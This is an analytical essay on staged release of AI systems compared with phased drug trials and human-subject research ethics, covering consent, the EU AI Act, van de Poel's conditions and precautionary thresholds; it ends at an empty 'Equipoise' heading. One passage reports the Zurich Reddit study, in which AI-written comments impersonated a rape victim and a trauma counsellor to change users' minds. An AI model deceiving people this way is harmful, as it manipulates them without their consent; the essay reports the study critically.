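# Staged Release of AI Systems to the Public and the Methods of Human-Subject Research

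## Staged release and the medical trial

Staged release is the practice of making an AI system available in steps, each to more people or with more of its abilities, with a decision before each new step. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the early text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019 and still uses the practice. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", agents that run all the time and act for their user without a prompt. At first, only Pro subscribers and some business customers could use them. By December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), dots were available to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to Pro and business customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Only Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can use dots to pay for purchases, and they must confirm every payment.

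Researchers have introduced new drugs to people in stages for more than half a century, following rules at each stage. An independent reviewer examines the plan, participants consent, and researchers decide in advance what they will measure. Could the same rules govern the release of an AI system? Several groups have proposed similar rules for AI in hospitals. But drug trials and software rollouts developed separately, to solve different problems.

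### How a drug reaches patients

Developers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, they must then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing it in people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the application includes animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the trials and the results of any earlier research in people. FDA staff have 30 days to review it. They rarely delay or stop a trial, but they can do so if, for example, it would expose participants to unreasonable risk or the material for volunteers is misleading.

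The trials then run in phases. Each has its own question, and its size follows from the question.

| Phase | Question | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are its acute side effects? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Are there signs that it works, and what side effects do patients have? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
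| 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% |
| 4 | What else appears once the drug is on sale? | Several thousand patients | Varies | Does not apply |

Before each trial, the researchers write a protocol that fixes who may take part, how many people they need, whether there will be a control group, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. A phase 2 trial is too small to prove a benefit, and its main use is to help researchers design phase 3. Most drugs tested on people never go on sale. The FDA's rates for each phase imply that of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, about 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass phase 3.

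Even 3,000 participants are too few to reliably detect a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients will probably miss it, because the chance that none of them will have it is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. The search for harm therefore continues after the FDA approves a drug, through phase 4 studies and post-market surveillance, which is the organised monitoring of a product once it is on general sale.

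### The rules for research on people

The ethical rules for research on people accumulated over time, most of them after a scandal. In 1947 the American judges who had tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out the Nuremberg Code, ten conditions for experiments on human beings. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent essential, and later ones let the subject leave and oblige the experimenter to stop if injury or death looks likely. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) applied such duties to doctors who do research on their own patients, and its 1975 revision added review of the protocol by an independent committee. The Belmont Report (1979) followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials had left several hundred black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It added three general principles (respect for persons, beneficence, and justice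 in who bears the burdens of research) and distinguished research from ordinary medical practice. The Common Rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1991, turned much of this into regulation for the research they conduct or fund. It requires a review board and, in most cases, informed consent, which means that a person voluntarily agrees to take part in research after learning its purpose and risks.

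All four documents assume an experimenter and an identifiable subject who can hear the risks and refuse. The documents offer much less to third parties, the people a system affects who neither use it nor agreed to its use.

### How software reaches users

Software companies developed staged release separately from medicine. A new version typically goes first to the company's own employees, then to perhaps 1% of users, then to 5%, 25% and everyone. At each step, engineers monitor crashes, error rates and response times. A setting on the company's servers controls which accounts get the new version, so engineers can widen the release, or reverse it within minutes, without asking anyone to install anything. A stage gate is a decision about whether a release moves to its next stage, based on conditions written beforehand. Each decision to widen a software release is a stage gate if the engineers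 have already written down what error rate would hold it back.

Engineers staged releases to keep their services reliable. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and a fault that reaches 1% of users does a hundredth of the damage it would do if it reached everyone. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system and recommends gradual rollouts, fast detection and safe reversal. Because these methods were meant to protect the service, an alarm goes off if a new version crashes for one user in a hundred, but engineers won't notice if it runs perfectly and leaves the same share of users worse off, unless someone has decided to look for that.

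A/B tests use much the same technical tools as staged releases, but their purpose is to compare versions. The company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B, usually through a calculation on the account number so that the same person always sees the same version. It then compares the two groups on some measure, such as purchases, time spent or return visits. Since only chance decided who got which version, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. A randomised phase 3 trial uses the same logic, but ordinary A/B tests lack its ethical safeguards. Users do not know that they are in a test, no outside committee has seen the plan, and the company measures whatever outcome it cares about.

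### Technology as an experiment on society

*Ethics in Engineering* (1983), a textbook by the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger, is built around the idea that a new product is an experiment on its users. Martin and Schinzinger argued that engineers always work with partial knowledge, so they cannot be sure how even a good design will turn out, and they learn what they got wrong from the product in use. Experimenters work the same way, but engineers usually have no control group and have not asked for the consent of the people affected. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe the public something like informed consent and must keep monitoring a product after its release.

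Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, two German sociologists, went further in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994). Some research, they held, cannot take place in a laboratory at all. Only a running nuclear plant fully tests the theory that the plant is safe, and only the release of a modified organism shows how it behaves in the open. Society then carries the risks of research while believing that the research is over. (Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, later proposed conditions under which such experiments would be acceptable.)

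The idea that a release is an experiment can be applied too broadly. If everything new counted as an experiment, the term would be useless, and even opening a restaurant would require approval from an ethics board. The idea applies best when the developer expects to learn about serious harms from the release itself. Staged release fits that description fairly well, since the purpose of the stages is to learn.

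It also fits a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In its first years, when it could still have been controlled easily, a British royal commission thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

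Staged release is an attempt to ease this dilemma by letting a developer learn from a few users while the release is still easy to reverse. It can work for harms that affect users one at a time, but some effects do not occur when only 1% of people have the system. If one pupil in a hundred has an AI assistant, teachers go on setting the same homework. If nearly all pupils have one, teachers may change what they set and how they mark it, which also affects the pupils without the assistant. Studying the first 1%, however carefully, will not reveal this. Drug trials seldom have this problem, because one patient's blood pressure pill does not affect the next patient (vaccines are the major exception). For AI, it is the main obstacle to borrowing the medical method.

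### Phases for AI in hospitals

Hospitals already run trials, so they were an obvious place to try the comparison. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) set out phases 0 to 4 for clinical AI beside those for drugs and medical devices. In phase 0, developers study users' needs and first test the algorithm on stored data. In phase 1, they set the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm, balancing false alarms against missed cases, much as a drug trial looks for the right dose. In phase 2, the intended users try the tool in a medical setting. Phase 3 is a clinical trial, which should compare clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing the tool alone against clinicians. Phase 4 monitors drift, the change in a tool's performance as patients and data change, which Park and colleagues liken to an antibiotic becoming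 less effective as resistance grows.

In this scheme, A/B tests are small experiments in controlled settings, used in phases 1 and 2. Consumer software companies run them on the live product, with samples that may be far larger than those in any phase 3 trial. The stepped-wedge trial, which Park and colleagues list for phases 3 and 4, more closely resembles staged release. Every hospital in the trial eventually gets the tool, but at different dates, so the rollout itself serves as the experiment, and researchers compare the hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting.

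Others have proposed similar staged schemes. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) used pre-clinical, exploratory and definitive phases followed by post-market surveillance. According to a 2026 column in Clinical Leader, Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues more recently adapted the four clinical phases to the deployment of AI across whole health systems. Medicine has also adopted methods from software. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (2022), a literature review, recommends automatic reversal of a faulty version and shadow deployment, in which a new version runs on real cases before anyone relies on its output. The roadmap in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) combines the two approaches.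 Under it, a hospital writes down its criteria for success, suspension and stopping, tests the tool on local data, and runs it in shadow where its advice could alter treatment, before beginning a limited pilot.

Practice lags well behind the schemes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, the equivalent of phase 4 in a medical trial.

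Park and colleagues were frank about where their analogy weakens. A drug acts on the body, whereas an AI tool acts through a person who has to read its output, understand it and decide what to do. Its effect therefore depends on how far that person trusts it, and either too much trust or too little can do harm. Software also changes. A pill in its tenth year on sale is the same pill, but an adaptive AI system may need several phases of evaluation again, all at once. They added that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools. (All six of them worked for IBM.)

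The analogy with medical trials is even weaker for a general assistant. A hospital tool has a defined task and patient group, so researchers can specify in advance what would count as a benefit. People use ChatGPT for tax questions, essays and company, and no single outcome can measure the benefit of all these uses.

### The present scale, and an example to carry forward

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI had reported 500 million at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. A software engineer regards a release to 1 per cent of users as a cautious first step, but 1 per cent of 1.2 billion is 12 million people. By medical standards, that is a release to the general public, because it is 4,000 times the size of the largest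 phase 3 trial in the FDA's range.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did in March 2025. In any given week, 0.15% of them are in acute distress, for whatever reason. The developer has an update ready, and there is some reason to suspect that it would raise the share to 0.18%.

The rise is three people in 10,000, and none of them would stand out, because most of the people in distress would have been in distress anyway. Across all users, the number in distress in a week would rise from 750,000 to 900,000, though some of the additional 150,000 would be the same people from one week to the next. If the developer gives the update to 1% of users first, about 9,000 of those 5 million people will be in distress in a week, compared with 7,500 without it. In a phase 3 trial of 3,000 people, half on the old version and half on the new, researchers should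 expect two or three cases in each half in one week, and they could not tell the two versions apart.

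## Deciding whether a release is research on people, and whose consent it needs

If a hospital with a federal research grant wanted to try this update on its patients, a review board would first have to approve the plan, including how the hospital would ask for consent. The developer can give it to 5 million people without asking anyone. Although the danger to each person is the same, American law treats the two cases differently because of the purpose of the work and the source of its funding.

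### The Common Rule's definition of research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom an investigator studies by interacting with them, intervening in their life, or using private information that identifies them. The 1% release fits most of this, because the developer picks accounts by a fixed procedure, changes what those users receive and compares the results. But the developer can say that it only wants to know whether to ship this update, and that knowledge about one product is not generalizable. The same rollout, with no difference that users would notice, would meet the definition if the engineers had planned from the start to publish a paper on chatbots and distress.

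Even then the rule would probably not apply, because no federal agency conducts or funds the release. Some universities choose to apply it to all their research, and a Maryland statute extends it to research in the state, whoever funds it. No American agency has to approve a chatbot, but a new drug needs the FDA's approval before it can go on the market. Drug companies' trials therefore have to meet ethics committee requirements just as universities' trials do, as Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*.

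Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, found no good reason to treat company research differently from academic research. Company research can also hurt people, as when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian. Both kinds take place on the same streets and websites, and either may aim at profit, public benefit or curiosity. Mollen was less sure whether professional duty is a reason to treat them differently. Scientists may owe the public more because the public pays them, but companies also rely on public roads and people's cooperation. Many companies have ethics committees, but these are voluntary, whereas a university's review board is mandatory and can stop a study.

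Mollen's case against the double standard is persuasive, but it does not show which standard should apply to both companies and academics. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, observed in 2015 that if companies may experiment on social media users without consent or oversight, academics could fairly ask for the same freedom. Mollen would rather raise the demands on companies, though he concedes that there is little evidence that ethics rules reduce harm.

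### Testing in real conditions under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before putting them on the market. The systems covered are those for uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring and critical infrastructure. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) summarises the conditions. The company must write a testing plan and have it approved by the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law says otherwise. In most cases the company must also register the test in an EU database. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason, and the company must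 be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company must also report serious incidents and is liable for any damage.

To obtain consent, the company must explain the aims of the test, its likely duration and inconvenience, the right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. It must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Law enforcement testing is exempt from the consent requirement where asking would prevent the test. The Act counts only people who participate in the testing as subjects, so it does not require consent from third parties.

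Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The regulation that amended the Act a few days earlier kept that date but postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The regulation also added an article under which member states may allow companies to test AI in products such as cars, aircraft and trains in real conditions. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but omits the one about reversible outputs, presumably because physical actions such as a car's swerve can't be reversed.

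None of this covers an ordinary chatbot update, so the 1% release falls outside the European rules as well as the American ones. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and such testing does not count as putting the system on the market. A general assistant is already on the market, and it has no single intended purpose, let alone one listed in Annex III. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not require users' consent either. Article 60 would apply if a company built a hiring tool on the same assistant and tested it on real applicants before selling it.

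### Facebook, Koko and Reddit

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Its software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one matching word from a standard list. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another, and it hid posts at random from control groups. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand. The effect was tiny, but Kramer and colleagues pointed out that at Facebook's scale even smaller effects would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

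The users did not know about the study. Mollen recounts that Facebook sought no ethical review, and that Cornell University's review board decided none was necessary because the Cornell researchers would work with data Facebook had already collected. He warns that other partnerships could deliberately leave the part of a study that would need approval to the partner that does not need it, which he calls regulatory arbitrage, though he does not accuse Facebook and Cornell of planning this. Review might not have stopped the study. Under the Common Rule, a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable, and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in 2014 that a board could properly have approved Facebook's study on those terms.

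Koko is an online service where strangers give each other emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to help answer about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which the person helping could send, edit or discard. Across some 30,000 messages, recipients rated the AI-assisted ones higher than those that people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers took this as an admission that Koko had deceived people in distress. He replied that the messages had carried a note about the bot, and that the work was exempt from informed consent rules. Koko published no protocol or paper, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

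The third case did go through an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some comments responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's age, sex and politics, which a second model had guessed from their past posts, and a third set came from a model trained on comments that had changed minds before. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. To be convincing, the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

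Zurich's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. But the advice was not binding, and a committee that can only advise cannot protect participants from a team that ignores it. The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team gave up on publishing. This was the only one of the three studies in which an ethics committee advised the researchers, and also the only one in which the researchers told their subjects outright lies.

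### Whether people object to experiments as such

These scandals might suggest that people simply dislike being experimented on. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that he printed the steps on every doctor's badge, others that he hung them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster and compared the results. Participants often rated the comparison as less appropriate than either policy on its own. The same happened in scenarios from self-driving cars to poverty relief, and even when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other, which medical ethicists call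 equipoise.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). In six studies, people judged either a corporate policy change or an experiment that tested it. They accepted experiments that tested only policies they found acceptable, even when the experiments involved deception or lacked consent. If they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment somewhat less than that policy.

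The three also offered a statistical explanation for Meyer's result. If half of a group rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half does the reverse, each policy averages 3. If each person then rates the experiment by the policy they like less, everyone gives it 1, and the experiment looks far less popular than either policy although nobody minds experiments. Patrick Heck, Meyer and others responded in 2020 with five studies in which 1,955 people each rated both the policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. This design answers the statistical objection fairly well, so some aversion to experiments is probably real, although it does not appear in every case.

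Public anger is therefore an unreliable guide to what needs consent. A developer that wanted to avoid complaints might do best to release the untested update to all 500 million users at once. That would expose a hundred times as many people as the 1% release and leave no one on the old version for comparison.

### Consent to a shared risk

Martin and Schinzinger treated informed consent as the main test of whether an engineer's experiment on the public is acceptable. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agreed that new technologies are experiments but thought individual consent could not serve as the test. In a clinical trial the patient usually bears the risk alone, but the risk of a nuclear meltdown falls on a whole region, and it may be impossible to list everyone it affects. Even with a complete list, requiring each person's consent would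 give each of them a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. Some risks of a new technology are also unknown, so nobody can tell people what they would be agreeing to.

Martin and Schinzinger had recognized part of this difficulty and proposed consent by proxy for cases where engineers cannot readily identify the individuals affected. The engineers would spread the information a rational person would need, in understandable form, and a group representing people with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk would consent for them. Van de Poel objected that they did not say how the group should decide. If consent must be unanimous, any one representative can still veto it. If a majority is enough, some people bear a risk that their own representatives rejected, and it is doubtful whether that still counts as informed consent. Van de Poel thought majority approval could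 be justified, but as a different way of respecting people's autonomy.

His argument is strong for reactors but weaker for the 1% release, because the developer has an account for every user and can ask for consent on screen. Users who refuse can't block the release, because they keep the old version while it goes ahead for others. The developer has also identified the main risk, a suspected three extra cases of distress in every 10,000 users, and could explain it in a sentence. Asking could bias the results, because people who agree to try an update may differ from those who don't, but the developer could limit this bias by randomising among those who agree.

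The argument does apply to people who have no say over the account. A user's children are affected if the user becomes distressed, but the developer does not know who the children are, so some form of collective approval is the only kind of consent available for them.

### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel proposed sixteen conditions in place of individual consent. He sorted the requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule under four principles of medical ethics, then rewrote them for technologies whose effects are uncertain. The table applies his conditions to the running example, on the assumption that the developer gives the update to a random 1% of accounts, monitors crashes and usage as usual, can restore the old version within minutes, and relies on its terms of service for consent.

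| Condition | Does the 1% release meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Non-maleficence (avoiding harm)** | |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Only if the developer has already tried simulated conversations and paid volunteers |
| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with care for privacy | No. Crash and usage figures do not show distress |
| 3. Possibility and willingness to adapt or stop | Possible, but there is no written commitment to stop |
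| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly. The harm stays within the 1%, but nobody has screened out users at risk |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more | Yes as to scale. It will learn little about distress |
| 6. Flexible set-up, with no lock-in | Yes, at this stage |
| 7. No undermining of resilience | Probably. The old version still serves 99% of users |
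| **Beneficence (doing good)** | |
| 8. Reasonable to expect social benefits | Depends on what the update is for |
| 9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping | Not unless the developer names who decides |
| **Respect for autonomy** | |
| 10. Subjects are informed | No |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimised bodies | No |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | No |
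| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Only by giving up the assistant |
| **Justice** | |
| 14. Vulnerable people are left out, better protected or particularly benefit | No |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Chance shares out the exposure, but the harm falls on people prone to distress |
| 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation | No |

The release does best on conditions 5 to 7, which careful engineers would meet anyway for reliability. It fails mostly on the conditions about what people know and who protects them.

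Van de Poel deliberately changed several medical rules. Helsinki and the Common Rule require weighing a study's expected benefits against its risks, but he thought nobody knows enough about a new technology to do this, so his condition 8 requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit. That requirement may be too weak. The developer can estimate 1,500 extra cases of distress a week in the first stage, so it ought to explain what makes them worth risking. A faster assistant would be a poor justification, but preventing serious medical errors might be a good one.

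Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective consent. Van de Poel worried that this could let a majority sacrifice a minority, and included conditions 12 to 16 to prevent it. Condition 14 matters most for the update because it covers vulnerable people, including the 750,000 users who are in distress in a given week even without the update. The developer could exclude accounts that show signs of distress, but it would have to examine private conversations to find them. It would also have to examine private conversations to measure distress for condition 2.

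Condition 16 is the hardest to satisfy. Restoring the old version does not undo a week of someone's distress. Of the 9,000 users in distress in the first stage, the update would have caused the distress of about one in six, but the developer could not compensate them because it could not tell them from the rest. It could offer help to all 9,000 if it knew who they were.

Some of the failures would be easy to fix. The developer could tell users about the update and the suspected risk, let them switch back to the old version, name the person who can stop the release, and write down what would make that person stop it. It could not arrange approval by a democratic body by itself. Van de Poel called the sixteen conditions prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, so a release that fails condition 11 is not automatically wrong, but its developer owes the public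 a reason for the failure.

### Language models and schools

Van de Poel wrote before chatbots were in wide use. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) applies the same four principles to language models, and begins by accepting that developers need to study the models in real settings. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities, cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test, and good results may not carry over to less controlled settings. Some benchmarks are presented as measures of fairness or safety without a clear definition of those terms. No benchmark can measure effects on society, such as the automation of jobs.

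Mollen's main doubt is about what happens after a developer finds a problem. Van de Poel had argued that a small, closely watched introduction lets people notice harm early and use what they learn to improve the design. Mollen replied that engineers can redesign a toaster or a car to remove a specific hazard, but a language model is too complex for a simple modification in response to one bad outcome, so monitoring may at best lead to a recall. Organisations that only pay for access to a model can decide whether and how to use it, but they cannot change it.

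This is a good objection to the hope of learning from harm, but a weaker one to the hope of stopping it. In the example, the developer could withdraw the update as soon as it saw more distress, which would protect people even if no engineer worked out why the new version upset them. But the developer would still have to decide what to release next with little idea of what had gone wrong. If each new version is another guess, users go through a series of trials, and the developer learns less from one trial about the next than van de Poel assumed.

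Mollen also doubts that people can opt out in practice. Someone whose employer or local authority tests a chatbot may be unable to avoid it without serious disadvantage, and people may not realise that a test is going on. His dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), concludes that researchers often cannot preserve consent and the right to withdraw in real-world research without severely altering the practice. The problem is clearest with cameras in a busy street. Consent and withdrawal are much easier to offer when people have personal accounts with a settings page, so a developer has less excuse for leaving them out there.

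In schools, the teacher is often the adult who might refuse on a pupil's behalf. Dekker and colleagues, including van de Poel, turned the sixteen conditions into four procedures for trying out AI in education: testing in steps, looking for side effects, explaining in advance why the tool should work, and democratic oversight. How strict the procedures are depends on how much the tool does without a teacher, which is rated on a six-level scale. At level 2 the tool supports a teacher who keeps full control, and at level 6 it runs everything.

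The steps are prototype trials, then a field experiment, then a field experiment with a representative sample. Dekker and colleagues recommend them for tools at the lower levels and would require them from level 4, where the teacher hands over oversight to the software part of the time. From that level on, researchers would also have to look actively for problems, with additional consent, instead of waiting for pupils to report them. At level 2, approval from an ethics committee and an advisory council of students and staff would be enough. From level 3, either body could refer a study to a public committee, and at level 6 they would have to.

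Three of the four procedures could work within existing research institutions, but the public committee would have to be created, probably at national level. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the scheme, and that it judges one planned use at a time, whereas students can use the same language model to get feedback on an essay or to cheat. The steps therefore suit a school's tutoring program better than the general assistant its pupils already have on their phones.

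### Whether "experiment" is the right word

Some philosophers think this whole approach starts from the wrong idea. Mollen cites Martin Peterson, who considers the idea of technology as a social experiment essentially irrelevant, and Sven Ove Hansson, who is among those who complain that it stretches the word "experiment" too far. The running example makes it easy to argue for irrelevance. The additional 150,000 cases of distress a week from a full release would be equally bad if everyone called it an ordinary product launch. What matters is how many people the release harms, whether they agreed and what they get in return, and one can ask all of that without mentioning experiments. Hansson has also raised what he calls the boundary problem of research ethics. A scientist who wants to interview people needs approval from a review board and a journalist does not, and it is hard to say what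 justifies the difference.

The complaint that the word "experiment" is being stretched applies less to van de Poel's version of the idea than to looser ones. He calls a technology experimental only while there is little experience of using it. Google's camera glasses met that condition, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. A release to 1% of users with a comparison group is an experiment even in the strict sense.

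Peterson's point is harder to answer, because most of the sixteen conditions would be sensible for any risky product, whatever it was called. But calling a release an experiment does add a duty to learn from it. A company that only sells a product has met its obligations if the product turns out to be harmless. If it exposes 5 million people to an update to find out what the update does, and never measures distress, it has failed them even if by luck nobody is worse off.

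## Setting the conditions to be met before release

If the developer of the update decides to measure distress, it should also decide, before the first users get the new version, what result would hold the release back. A precautionary threshold is a level of danger, or of uncertainty about danger, at which a release must wait or the developer must add safeguards.

A threshold has to specify the harm, the evidence that counts, who bears the burden of proof, and what the developer will do if the release crosses it. A developer who only promises not to release anything unsafe has specified none of these. For the update, the harm could be that the share of users in acute distress in a given week rises by more than one person in 10,000. The evidence could be a comparison between users of the two versions, using a method fixed in advance. If the rise exceeded the limit, the developer would restore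 the old version.

The burden of proof alone can decide whether an update is released. A trial of 3,000 people is too small to tell whether the updated assistant causes more distress than the current one. The update will therefore go ahead if the rule is to release it unless the trial shows a rise in distress, but it will wait if the trial must first show that there is no rise. American law puts the burden on the maker of a new drug, but nobody has assigned it for most software, so in practice updates go ahead.

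### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy, and people use the name for two different rules. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this rule, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The developer therefore could not ignore the suspected rise in distress merely because nobody had proved it. But the rule does not specify what the developer should do, and any measure must still be cost-effective.

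The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, partly adopted this position by placing the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. Taken literally, the strong version would forbid even the 1% release, although that release may be the only way to find out whether the update is safe.

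Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids delay as well as release. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe, some patients may die for lack of it. Nobody has shown that withholding the drug is safe, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thought people miss this contradiction because they notice some risks and ignore others, and tend to treat the status quo as harmless. Similarly, if an update to an AI system gave better advice to people with chest pain, keeping the old version would harm some of them.

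In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel argued that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires both consistency and efficiency. People applying the principle first decide how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before they act. Consistency requires them to apply the same standard to harms the precaution might cause. Suppose a developer acts on any plausible evidence of lasting harm to 10,000 people. It can consistently delay a feature that summarises emails, because the delay threatens nobody with lasting harm. Delaying a tool that detects cancer might well harm 10,000 people, so the developer has to find another precaution, such as releasing the tool with close monitoring. Efficiency requires the developer to choose the least burdensome precaution among those that pass this test. If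 two weeks of testing would protect people as well as six, it should test for two.

Steel's reply removes the contradiction, but people still have to choose the standard, and a developer in a hurry could set it so high that nothing meets it.

Others limit strong precaution to catastrophes. In 2006, Sunstein himself proposed that when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can put probabilities on them, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a similar rule that year for cases where the threat is realistic, the probabilities are unknown, and people would gain little they care about by taking the risk. That last condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because developers expect their systems to cure diseases and make people richer. The rule also doesn't cover the update, since 150,000 extra cases of distress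 a week would be serious but not a catastrophe.

### Weighing delay against release

For harms like these, the developer can try to compare the benefit lost by waiting with the harm that waiting would prevent. Let the total benefit to users from one week of the update be 1. Suppose the update has a 2% chance of doing serious harm on full release, and that this harm would be 1,000 on the same scale. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 1,000, or 20.

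The developer is considering a six-week stage in which only a few users get the update, so everyone else would lose about six weeks of its benefit. If the stage would catch half of the harms from the update in time, it would prevent harm equal to ten weeks of benefit and be worth having. If it would catch only a fifth, it would prevent harm equal to four weeks of benefit, which is less than users would lose by waiting. The stage breaks even if it catches 30% of the harms.

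A slow release is therefore not necessarily a careful one. If the engineers monitor only crashes and response times, they will catch almost no cases of distress, and the six weeks will lose 6 units and save almost nothing. Another six weeks would lose another 6 units, and would have to raise the share of harms caught by 30 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 80%, to make up for that loss.

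The calculation depends on the probability of harm, which is usually unknown. For a stage that catches half of all harms, the break-even probability is 1.2%. If experts' guesses range from 0.2% to 5%, the stage would save anywhere from 1 to 25, and the calculation cannot settle whether the stage is worthwhile. But it narrows the question to whether the probability of harm is above 1.2%, which is easier to discuss than whether the update is "safe".

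Irreversible losses are a deeper problem. Assigning the harm a value of 1,000 implies that 1,000 weeks of benefit would make up for it, which is hard to believe if people have died. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher also showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because whoever makes it can no longer use what they learn later. A developer can withdraw an update from its own servers in minutes. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot take them back because anyone can keep a copy. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when publishing weights, even if the odds of harm are the same.

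The calculation also adds up losses and gains that fall on different people. Hundreds of millions of users each lose a little from a delay, while a few people, some of them third parties, would bear the harm. Suppose the developer earns a third of the benefit as revenue but would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. The stage that catches half of all harms would then cost the developer 2 in revenue and save it 1. The stage would benefit society overall, but a developer that looked only at its own accounts would skip it.

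### Equipoise

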